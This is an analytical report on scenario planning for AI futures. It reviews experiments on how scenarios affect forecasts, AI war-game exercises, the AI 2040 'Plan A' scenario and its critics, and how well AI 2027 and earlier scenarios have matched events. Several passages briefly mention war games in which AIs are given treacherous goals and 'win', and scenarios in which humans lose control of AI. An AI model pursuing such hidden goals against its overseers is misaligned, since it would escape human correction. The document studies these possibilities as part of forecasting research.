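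Kuhn and Sniezek reached the opposite result in 1996. They had psychology students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate over five decades. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group who had read none. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest two possible reasons why this result differed from Schoemaker's. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the subjects they were forecasting.

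Phadnis and colleagues studied the question in workshops at three American transport agencies, which were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants, who make such decisions for a living, included company owners, executives and government planners. Each expert first judged the investments without a scenario, then spent the morning on one scenario with a small group. In the afternoon, all the groups met to compare how the investments would do in each scenario.

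Experts who read a single scenario tended to change their judgements to fit it. At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, 63 percent of the changed opinions about investments that suited an expert's scenario became more favourable, compared with an average of 47 percent for all changed opinions. When an investment was wasteful in that scenario, 69 percent of the changed opinions became less favourable. The researchers had assigned the scenarios largely at random, so an expert's view of a port or railway depended partly on which scenario that expert received.

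By contrast, working with several scenarios left average confidence unchanged at 81 percent at the second workshop, although 69 percent of individual judgements changed in some way. At the third workshop, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways of investing. After they worked with the scenarios, the least flexible option, which committed money to specific projects, fell from 65 to 50 percent of choices, while one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 percent.

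Greater flexibility is a sensible response to an uncertain future, but the workshops don't prove that the scenarios caused it. Phadnis and colleagues couldn't include a control group because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussion with people from other organisations might have had a similar effect without the scenarios. The questionnaire also identified for experts which options were more flexible.

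In a laboratory study, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Participants used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as forecasts. Those who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that performed well across the whole range of possible conditions, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

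In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) used a business game in which players had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Players who first imagined several futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had been very successful for them. The head of an AI company who has done well by moving fast might be similarly hard to persuade.

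### When several scenarios still mislead

Giving people several scenarios isn't enough on its own. In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for phones and tablets and asked for forecasts. Some students saw only the graphs, while others also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product. The researchers had generated the demand figures by adding random variation to a constant level of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

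Students without scenarios were off by about 17 units on average, and those with scenarios by 23 or 24. A standard forecasting program was off by about 11. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. The true standard deviation of demand was 12.5 units for some products and 25 for others, but the students' answers implied roughly 5 or 6 in every group.

Goodwin and colleagues think the students favoured whichever scenario matched the latest figure. If demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed right and the pessimistic one was easy to dismiss, so the students read even more meaning into noise. Something similar could happen to readers of AI scenarios. A story about an intelligence explosion may seem obviously right after an impressive model is released, as may a story about a plateau after a disappointing one.

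The experiment was a hard test for scenarios because nothing in them could produce a better forecast than the average of past demand. People can learn from real scenarios about causes that past figures don't reflect. But Goodwin and colleagues also cite earlier work by Schnaars and Topol, whose participants became more confident but no more accurate after seeing optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios together. Abdelwahed and colleagues call the evidence that scenario planning counters bias "mixed", which fits these results.

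Some of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers asked people to do. The clearest benefits appeared when people had to choose a strategy, and the clearest harms when they had to give a probability or a forecast, although Schoemaker's wider ranges are an exception. A fisheries manager can prefer a strategy that would survive a collapse in fish stocks without knowing whether the chance of collapse is 5 or 15 percent. Tversky and Kahneman allow for uses like this, accepting that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities.

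The number of scenarios also matters, mainly because readers given only one have nothing to compare it with. In the transport workshops, a single scenario moved experts towards whatever suited it, while comparing several moved them towards flexibility. But the comparison only helps if readers take each scenario seriously. If they dismiss one of two, they are left with a single scenario and the impression that they have considered both sides.

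It is less clear how much it matters who writes the scenarios. Healey and Hodgkinson's players benefited from imagining futures themselves, but Carroll's students also imagined a result themselves and became biased towards it. The difference may be that the players imagined several futures and the students only one. People who write their own scenarios also discover which parts they can't explain, which readers of a finished story may never notice.

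Asking for probabilities can help or harm, depending on the method. If people judge each story separately, their probabilities may add up to 133 percent. Having to divide 100 percent among the stories and "none of these" will at least make them notice the conflict.

While writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's team discarded drafts, watched about 25 war games end in different ways and argued over probabilities, which gave them fairly good protection against overconfidence. Most readers see only the finished story, and nobody asks them to estimate how likely it is. The second ending gives them an alternative, but only for events after October 2027. Readers may therefore gain more confidence from the scenario than its writers did.

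### Readers of AI scenarios

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027* and compared their beliefs with those of people who hadn't. The available studies test other material about AI, but they give some idea of how easily views change.

Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts' forecasts for the same kind of AI can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded. So a long, vivid story could plausibly shift readers' forecasts as much, at least for a while.

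Dates alone seem to have less effect on the public. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a study by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. They gave people different forecasts for the arrival of transformative AI, ranging from 2026 to 2060. The earlier dates made people slightly more worried, but didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. A scenario might have a larger effect because it describes what would happen to someone's job, or a smaller one because readers can dismiss it as fiction.

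In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report much larger changes. They surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and audience questions. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity if development went ahead unimpeded, and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20 percent lowered their estimate and none raised it. The median estimate for the whole group afterwards was 70 percent.

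This shows that such an event can change newcomers' stated opinions within an evening, but it is weak evidence about the effect of scenarios. The book contains the story of Sable, but the audience also heard arguments and objections. There was no control group, people who attend such an event are not typical, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The difference between newcomers and experts is consistent with the transport workshops. At the first workshop, the experts who had been most certain changed only 36 percent of their judgements after reading one scenario, compared with almost 70 percent for the rest.

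*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a small experiment on the LessWrong forum's Telegram channel, which suggests that a story doesn't always make the thing it describes seem likelier. In the experiment, 42 people estimated how likely various kinds of cooperation between America and China were. About half of them first imagined being the American president and learning of a Chinese breakthrough in AI, which may have raised their estimates. The result is tentative because an experiment with about 21 people in each group can reliably detect only very large differences. If people's estimates typically varied by 20 percentage points, for example, the two groups' averages would have to differ by about 18 points for the experiment to detect the difference reliably.

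A frightening scenario could make readers more hopeful about a treaty, even if it also made them more worried about AI. Someone who imagines a dangerous race may conclude that both governments would want to stop it.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts one of four texts. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which the survey describes as a "vivid, emotionally resonant scenario in the near future". The others were a summary of AI safety concerns by the researcher Stuart Russell, a warning about other technologies by Bill Joy, and an ordinary news article about AI. The texts differ in their authors and arguments as well as in vividness, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of telling a story.

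*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asks people for their views before and after they read a packet, a design that researchers could adapt. One packet contains articles, rather than a scenario, about severe, large-scale risks from AI. The study includes it to check whether a single reading session can shift opinions enough for the survey to detect.

In a better test of *AI 2027*, one group would read the full scenario and another would read a plain list of its main claims, without the characters and scenes. A third group would read an equally detailed story in which AI develops slowly, and a fourth would read something unrelated. Researchers would ask everyone how likely it is that people lose control of AI by a certain date, and how likely it is that this happens roughly as *AI 2027* describes. They would ask again a month later, since a brief effect would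 hardly matter for policy. If the full story raised these estimates much more than the plain list did, the detail would be adding to the persuasive effect of the main claims, though some of it might be explanation that readers needed.

A fall in share prices after a scenario is published doesn't show that investors believed it. In February 2026, Citrini Research, a financial research firm, published a scenario in which AI causes an economic crisis, and news reports linked it to a fall in share prices. But prices respond to many things at once, and even if the scenario did cause the fall, traders who thought it absurd might have sold because they expected other people to take it seriously.

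## Role-play and plan scenarios: checking how the actors would behave

A writer working alone decides what every president, general and chief executive in a scenario does, and can easily make them do whatever the plot requires. One way to check whether the actors would behave that way is to give each role to a different person and see what they do. Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, tried this around 1999, when the government was splitting the state generator into competing firms. Its executives played the managers of those firms in a series of trading games, but ignored the results because they clashed so badly with what the executives believed about the market. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) quotes a manager who later admitted that the games had correctly predicted what happened, as the company found out "to our cost".

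### How a tabletop exercise works

Each player in a tabletop exercise gets a role and some private aims. Play goes in turns, each covering perhaps a few months. The players bargain, then tell the referee their actions, openly or in secret. The referee decides what happens, using rules, judgement or dice, and describes the new situation. By the end, the group has produced a complete path that nobody planned in advance.

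Suppose the player acting as president orders the leading AI company to stop training its next model. A writer who needs a pause in the story will probably have the company obey. But the player running the company mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival, so she announces that training has stopped but secretly tells the referee that she is moving it to a data centre abroad. The player running China hears only the announcement and has to decide whether to believe it. The referee then rolls a die to determine whether Chinese spies find the data centre. They do, and the pause collapses after two months.

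Players also see the facts from their own role's side, which is hard for an author working alone. Green describes an experiment in which Linda Babcock and colleagues gave people identical papers about a legal dispute and told half to act as the complainant's lawyer and half as the defendant's. The two groups disagreed about what a fair judgement would be, because each read the papers in its own favour. An author who has to imagine both lawyers may make them more reasonable than they would really be.

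AI Futures Project had run its role-play exercise more than 30 times by 2025. Each game takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. It starts in April 2027 in the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy. One player acts for the AIs, whose goals are drawn at random from a mix of good and bad ones. The endings vary widely, but every game has had cyberattacks. In some games, the governments hardly react and leave power to the leading company.

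*Intelligence Rising*, an older exercise, grew out of the survey of ways to explore AI's future in which Avin criticised fiction as a guide. Avin thought role-plays and similar group exercises were perhaps the most promising tools available, if they were realistic and drew on data. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), academics have been refining the game since 2019. Players use cards and dice, and represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. After 43 games over four years, its facilitators reported that races between players were destabilising, that international agreements often emerged but were fragile, and that cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change everything.

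Axios treats these games as support for the fear that competition will drive companies to adopt unsafe technology. They do support it somewhat, since many different groups of players ran into the same trouble. But a game in which players develop AI as rival governments and companies will tend to produce a race.

Some organisers run games more for practice than for prediction, and a game can be good practice even if its particular crisis never happens. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* have put policymakers, business leaders and academics through hundreds of simulated crises so that they can practise such decisions before they have to make them for real.

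### Role-play as a way of forecasting

Green tested whether role-plays predict what people in a conflict will decide. He gave three kinds of forecasters the same descriptions of six real conflicts that few people would recognise, and the same lists of possible decisions. The first were 290 people who picked the decision they thought most likely. The second were 21 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. The third were 933 people, mostly students, who acted out the conflicts in groups. In a nurses' pay dispute, for example, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They argued for about an hour, then recorded what they had agreed.

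The table shows how often each method picked the decision that the real people had made. The "Chance" column shows how often someone choosing at random from the list would have been right.

| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand money from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a commercial partnership | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
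| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company considers buying new plants | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
| A drug company's interests conflict with its customers' | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

People who only read about a conflict predicted its outcome about as well as chance. Game theorists did somewhat better, though those with more than ten years' experience were no more accurate than beginners. Role-play was much more accurate on average. Even in its worst case, the artists' protest, 13 of the 14 groups reached the real decision or a similar one.

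Game theorists predicted better than the role-players only in the drug company conflict. No one in the room represented the customers, and the real directors looked after their own interests, so working out those interests was enough to predict what the directors would do. In the other five conflicts, people had to face one another, and reasoning about their interests from outside worked much less well.

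The result held up when Green extended the comparison to eight conflicts in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004). Role-plays were right 62 percent of the time, game theorists 31 percent and students using their own judgement 32 percent. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), Armstrong had already suspected that game theorists only appeared to beat ordinary judgement in the first study because its design favoured them. Armstrong is not a neutral critic, since much of the role-play data came from his own earlier experiments, but the follow-up results were consistent with his suspicion.

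Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that experts who used no formal method were also right only about a third of the time. Forecasters who looked systematically for similar past conflicts were right 45 percent of the time. That method is hard to apply to a treaty on superintelligence, because there are few similar cases.

These experiments are good evidence that role-play can predict a single decision by a few people within a fairly short time. A game about AI covers several years and dozens of decisions, each of which changes the next. If a role-play had a 64 percent chance of getting each of five successive decisions right, it would get all five right only 0.64⁵, or about 11 percent, of the time. Green's players also chose from three to six options, whereas nobody can give the players of an AI game a complete list.

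### What the AI games take for granted

The referee of an AI game has to decide how fast research goes, whether a cyberattack works and how persuasive a very capable AI can be. Nobody knows the answers, so the referee's opinions become facts in the game. The starting position matters just as much. Most of the AI Futures Project's games end in superintelligence, but they begin with AI research already speeding up, so those endings are weak evidence about whether superintelligence is near. If the AIs' goals are drawn at random, the number of games in which the AIs turn out treacherous depends partly on how many treacherous goals the organisers put in.

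*AI 2027* uses ideas from the games, and the games now start from its story, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Changing one role can reverse the outcome. In one variant of the exercise, an unusually cautious and competent American government led an agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious and competent one, and the AIs won easily. China had much less to bargain with, because America had more computing power and was already ahead. Luck may explain part of the difference, since each variant was a single game. Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, so a different player might also have changed the result.

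The realism of a role-play may also depend on who is playing. The AI Futures Project's players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. Green's finding that expertise made no difference is somewhat reassuring, but most of his students were playing people much like those they might meet, such as managers and union negotiators. An American AI researcher playing a member of China's leadership may account for China having fewer chips but otherwise still behave like an American AI researcher. Playing the AI is even harder, for the reasons Vinge's editor gave him.

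Thirty games is also a small sample for estimating how likely an outcome is. If a world war breaks out in 3 of 30 games, its true frequency in such games could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. An outcome that never occurs in 30 games could still happen in nearly one game in ten. Running many more games would take a lot of time, since a single four-hour game for 12 people uses 48 person-hours. By comparison, Green estimated that ten role-plays of one conflict, including a week to write the description, would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time.

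Organisers could learn more from the same number of games by changing one assumption at a time. If ten games with a fast AI and ten with a slow one all ended with the same broken treaty, the AI's speed was probably not the cause.

### Scenario scrutiny

A writer can do some of this checking without gathering a dozen people. Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project recommends "scenario scrutiny," under which anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better. The team suggests asking throughout what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If an actor has an obvious reason to cheat and the story doesn't mention it, the writer has probably just assumed that the actor won't.

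One proposal is that governments should retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as they have done after earlier inventions. A writer who puts this in a scenario has to say which jobs the workers move into. If displaced accountants become electricians, the writer has to say whether there were enough vacancies and how long electricians' jobs will be safe, since the AIs that replaced the accountants are meanwhile working on robots. The comparison with earlier inventions begins to look weak, because those inventions couldn't also do the new jobs.

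Another common proposal is that America should beat China to human-level AI. The essayist Gwern, whom the team quotes, asks what America would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until China catches up. These options lead to very different futures, and a plan to "win the race" doesn't specify which one America would choose.

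The team's most useful example is a mistake it made while drafting what became *AI 2040*. The writers wanted America and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human, then asked how each government would know that the other had stopped. A robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking this, and much of that technology did not exist. So earlier in the story they added a crash programme to develop it, named after Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly.

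Writing the story also changed what the team wanted governments to do now. Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology for checking a pause would take one or two years to get ready, so supporters of a pause can't leave the checking for the negotiators to arrange. If inspectors need the technology for a deal in 2029, work has to start in about 2027, before the president who would sign the deal takes office. Alexander has since recommended grants to organisations developing the technology.

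A role-play might have exposed the same gap as soon as the Chinese player asked for proof. Writing had the advantage of letting the team go back two years in the story, repair it and continue.

The test's result depends on which future the writer starts from. Kokotajlo's team argues that making AI companies legally liable for harm would hardly help in the world of *AI 2027*, because the threat of a lawsuit would not much affect the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. Someone who mainly fears criminals misusing AI could reply that, in the future they have in mind, courts still work and companies still fear them. The team accepts this and says the method is meant partly to bring out such disagreements. For a policy whose supporters claim only a small benefit, the team suggests finding a scenario where the policy matters and then asking how much the writer had to change the default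 story to get there.

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The team compares it to asking a construction firm for a blueprint and calculations showing that the building will stand. A city wouldn't hire a firm just because it had a blueprint, but it would be foolish to hire one that couldn't produce one.

Green's experiments suggest that scrutiny also has a weakness. A writer who works out every actor's incentives without role-play is doing roughly what the game theorists did, who predicted real decisions only about a third of the time. AI Futures Project says its exercises produce scenarios roughly in equilibrium because each player follows the incentives of a role. But the players in Green's experiments probably did well partly because they got angry, stubborn or friendly, and a writer reasoning only from incentives might leave those reactions out.

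One reader made a similar objection, pointing to American tariffs and export controls that seemed to come from ego or whim. The reader thought a public insult from Xi Jinping could change American AI policy even if it didn't affect American interests. The team had already said that actors don't always serve their own interests, but that a writer should explain why when they don't. This rule is sensible, but it may lead writers to include too few actions driven by pride, since only departures from self-interest need a special explanation.

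AI Futures Project concedes four costs of the method:

- Readers may argue about details that don't matter. Writers can't easily put "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" into a story, so readers can't tell which parts the writers are sure of, or which parts hold up the rest. Notes and supplements help.
- A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and a busy official will still need the list.
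- Writers may become more confident because they have been concrete, while remaining confused about whatever they skipped. Outside reviewers can catch some of this.
- Writers may plan too closely for one future. The team thinks this is perhaps the biggest risk, and advises choosing policies that would also work in many others.

The experiments on overconfidence suggest the last two are serious. To address the last, the team recommends writing many scenarios with different starting points. That is good advice, but a scenario as long as *AI 2027* takes several people months, so few planners will write more than one or two. The team says even a one-page scenario is better than nothing, and ten short ones might protect a planner better than one long one.

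### AI 2040: a recommendation in the form of a story

*AI 2040: Plan A* applies this method to the whole problem of superintelligence. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, and published it on 9 July 2026, after critics had complained that *AI 2027* offered no practical way forward.

*AI 2040* is mainly a recommendation, but it also contains a conditional forecast. AI Futures Project says it does not expect governments to carry out Plan A, but that the scenario describes the effects it thinks would follow if they did. Similarly, a doctor can predict that a patient's blood pressure will fall if he takes his pills, whether or not she expects him to take them.

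In the story, the 2028 presidential election is largely about AI. The new president proposes a deal to China, and in 2029 the two governments agree not to race to superintelligence. Companies have to publish their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. AI improves under a shared limit until superintelligence arrives in 2040.

Alexander says the story's central rule is that America is wise "by narrative fiat", but all other countries have to behave believably and try to thwart America whenever they would benefit. The writers spent much of their effort working out why China would agree. In their story, Chinese leaders also worry that AI is moving too fast and disrupting society, and can't rule out that it will kill everyone. They are losing the race as well, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

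The writers also assume that each side hides as many chips as it can, rather than having China keep the deal out of goodwill. They estimate that inspectors would find about 98.5 percent of the chips. The remaining 1.5 percent sets a deadline for the plot, because they calculate that a secret project using those chips could produce a dangerous AI, though only after more than ten years.

They also have reason to hurry because international agreements can collapse. New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If a treaty on AI had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, but only an 8 percent chance of lasting 50. This is why people in the scenario use the time to make AI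 safe instead of simply waiting.

Kokotajlo offers a more hopeful comparison in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox introduce. America and the Soviet Union went from near-enemies to allies during the Second World War, and their officials were in constant contact about who would do what, even though the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb project throughout. Kokotajlo imagines Plan A working the same way, with hundreds of officials talking every day rather than leaders just signing a treaty. The wartime alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust, but these two had a common enemy that was already invading one of them.

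*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other choices America could make. America could sabotage foreign AI projects to gain time (Plan B), use up its lead on a short slowdown (Plan C), race ahead (Plan D), or shut down advanced AI development (Plan S). The team has some sympathy for a shutdown but thinks that countries would be reluctant to join one and that it wouldn't last.

Kokotajlo gave Alexander several reasons for publishing Plan A, and the one Alexander remembers most is that it sets a minimum standard. When a politician proposes a ban on data centres or a retraining programme, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is as good as Plan A. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in nearly as much depth, and he wants people to write competing scenarios, both predictions and recommendations. His complaint is fair,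 because an abstract plan can fit many futures without anyone noticing its contradictions. But a long, detailed plan can still be worse than a short one.

The paper puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 percent risk of catastrophe even if the plan is carried out, so the chance that governments carry it out and avoid catastrophe is about 4 to 17 percent. Plan A is a recommendation, and a better test of it is how much it would improve people's chances compared with the alternatives, though these odds would make it a poor prediction.

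### Objections to Plan A

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions from across the AI world in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). Several people who work on AI safety called Plan A the best plan anyone had written. Nate Soares doubted that it would work as written, but thought it might produce evidence that would persuade world leaders to shut AI development down. Others rejected the premise, including the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found the scenario so implausible that he struggled to know where to start.

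Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had helped to criticise and improve the drafts, called the form an optimistic forecast and argued that readers can't tell which events the writers are recommending and which they included for realism. The citizens' dividend is an example. In the story, AI makes the country rich enough to pay everyone, and the government does. The payments depend on Congress behaving well as well as on the predicted wealth. Alexander partly admits the difficulty. He says the writers' "excuse" for so much political will is that trustworthy AI forecasters help voters and politicians choose better policies, which is itself a hopeful prediction.

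Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopes from the expectations. Zvi thinks no story can avoid mixing the two. The supplement is an answer for critics who look it up, but marking the hopeful events in the story itself would help more readers. Readers who disagreed with a marked event would know it was advice, and could argue about whether it was good advice rather than whether it was likely.

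Ngo also wanted the writers to remove the dates, so that people would discuss the details instead of the year 2040. Zvi replied that critics would have mocked a plan without dates. A story about deals that weaken over time and hidden chips that become dangerous after a decade would also make little sense without dates.

Many more people objected to the politics. Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale", in which world leaders suddenly set aside greed and personal interest. One critic couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country. Another, Yishan, thought China might accept equality in AI but never a deal that kept it permanently behind, while others expected America to insist on staying ahead. If, for example, China won't accept less than 45 percent of the world's AI computing power and America won't accept less than 60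 percent, no division would satisfy both.

Zvi replies that what governments will accept can change very quickly. Hardly anyone in January 2020 expected lockdowns or trillions of dollars in emergency payments, and both came within months. This is a good reason not to call Plan A impossible, but a weaker reason to expect it, because governments never adopted the vast majority of policies that seemed unthinkable, and people forget those. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into something compelling.

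Scenario scrutiny means checking whether every actor is following its incentives, but *AI 2040* exempts the American government from that check. This is a deeper problem than whether the plan is popular. The exemption is reasonable in one respect, because the plan is advice to that government, and nobody can give advice while assuming that no one will take it. But a government may well adopt the plan and later abandon it, so the scenario should also describe what happens then. America holds presidential elections in 2032 and 2036, between the deal and 2040. If the plan has an 80 percent chance of surviving each election, it has a 64 percent chance of surviving both. China would probably change leaders too, since Xi Jinping would turn 87 in 2040.

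The most important question is therefore how well the plan works when governments carry it out badly. Greenblatt claims it is fairly robust to this, because most of the benefit comes from openness about research and checking what others are doing. Kokotajlo has also moved towards a version that depends less on China at the start. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China as well, since Chinese companies build largely on American progress.

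The story's omissions show the same weakness. The reader who asked why no president takes over the AI companies gave several reasons to expect a takeover. In the scenario, the 2028 candidates compete to offer ever more dramatic ideas about AI, and the reader thinks the simplest one, a takeover, would win. American law already gives the president emergency powers over industry, and Prohibition showed that the country is capable of drastic measures. The reader also doubts that a government that believed in superintelligence strongly enough to make a deal with China would leave the technology in private hands.

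The plan holds that neither a few chief executives nor a single president should control the most capable AIs, so one reply is that a takeover would defeat its purpose. The story assumes that America chooses well, so the writers could leave a takeover out. That explains why they don't recommend one, but it doesn't show that a frightened government would refrain from it. The team evidently considers a takeover possible, because its example of an awkward sentence for a story was about nationalisation. A branch in which the government seizes the companies in 2030 and China has to decide whether the deal still holds would have been a harder test of the plan than the published story.

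Many critics think none of this matters because they don't expect superintelligence soon. Zvi agrees that anyone with that view should oppose Plan A, since it has real downsides. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He would oppose the plan if he were confident that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030. He suggests that both sides agree now on a list of warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 percent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the agreement, because people have ignored supposed red lines before.

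Role-play could test the political premise with fairly little effort. The exercise with a cautious, competent American government tested what might happen after a wise choice, but not whether a president would make it. Organisers could instead give the president's player the ordinary aims of a politician, such as winning the next election and pleasing donors, and start the game in 2028. If two games in 20 ended in a deal with China, the other 18 would show the writers where their plan failed and whose decisions caused it to fail, though the result would not prove that the true chance of a deal was 10 percent.

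## Comparing scenarios with what happened

Most of the period covered by the older AI scenarios is now over, though nobody can yet check whether governments would keep a deal like the one in *AI 2040*. *What 2026 Looks Like* and the part of *AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's team considered most reliable both end this month. Comparing these scenarios with events is hard because a story mixes figures, plot and background, and its writer rarely states how confident they are in any of them.

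### How to score a story

A grader should first split the story into separate claims and write them all down before looking up any answers. *AI 2027* mentions in a single sentence that many people fear for their jobs in late 2026 and that 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The claim about the protest is easy to check, but the one about fear is nearly impossible to get wrong because "many people" could mean almost any number.

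Listing every claim before grading prevents the grader from remembering only the successes. If a story makes 200 claims and 30 percent come true, its admirers can list 60 successes, which makes the story look highly accurate to anyone who doesn't know about the other 140 claims. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its whole record. Of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. Its success rate is 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial successes, so the result depends somewhat on the scoring method even when every forecast is counted.

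Some claims are still open when they are graded, and a grader who likes the story will be tempted to call them "on track". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay, tries to prevent this by stating in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

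Graders need to treat a scenario's quantities and its plot events differently. A company's revenue can reach the predicted level early or late, so a grader can measure how fast reality is moving compared with the story. A plot event either happens or doesn't, and later events often depend on it. If China never steals an American model, it makes little sense to count OpenBrain's reaction to the theft as a second mistake.

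A correct claim also deserves credit only if a simpler method would have missed it. Someone who predicts that next year's phones will have more memory has shown no foresight. The grader can compare a predicted quantity with a trend line or, as a harder test, with a survey of other forecasters. For an event in the plot, the grader can check how often similar events happen anyway.

### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

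In the introduction to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's co-authors list four correct predictions from his 2021 scenario: chain-of-thought (AIs writing out their reasoning before they answer), inference scaling (using more computing power on each answer to improve it), sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. He published the scenario more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

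The prediction about training runs is the least impressive of the four. Outside estimates put the cost of training GPT-3 in 2020 at about $5 million. If costs had tripled every year, they would have passed $100 million in early 2023, so extrapolating at that rate would have done nearly as well as the story. Extrapolation could not have predicted the export controls, which the United States imposed in October 2022. The chain-of-thought prediction deserves some credit too, although a few users of GPT-3 had already noticed that it did better when it worked step by step.

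The same introduction states that the scenario "got many things wrong", but doesn't list them. One error concerns Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and betray one another. In the scenario, AIs reach the level of human experts at the game in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero was already beating most human players in an online league in 2022.

Kokotajlo made a more important error about politics. He expected that by 2026, AI-driven propaganda and censorship would divide the internet into territories with separate ideologies, including one for the Western left and another for the Western right. China's internet was already separate, but Americans of both parties still mostly use the same few AI assistants.

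Other claims could be judged either right or wrong. In the story, the age of the AI assistant finally dawns in 2026, but the story doesn't define "assistant". The claim looks right if the word means agents that carry out long tasks on their own, which now exist, but late if it includes ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were asking for help years earlier.

The record is still unusually good for a five-year forecast of a fast-moving technology. It doesn't provide a hit rate, however, because a list of successes omits the total number of predictions. The two misses suggest that Kokotajlo was better at predicting what engineers would do than how society would react. If that is also true of *AI 2027*, its figures for computing power deserve more trust than its political predictions.

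### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their own scenario with what had happened. For each quantity, they calculated a pace, where 1 means events are keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. Overall, they estimated that events were moving at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

| Prediction for 2025 | *AI 2027* | What happened |
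|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue by the end of the year | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The bug-fixing score had been 72 percent when the team made the prediction, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents also overestimated the score. They expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the actual score was 81. They predicted revenue less accurately than *AI 2027* did, underestimating the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

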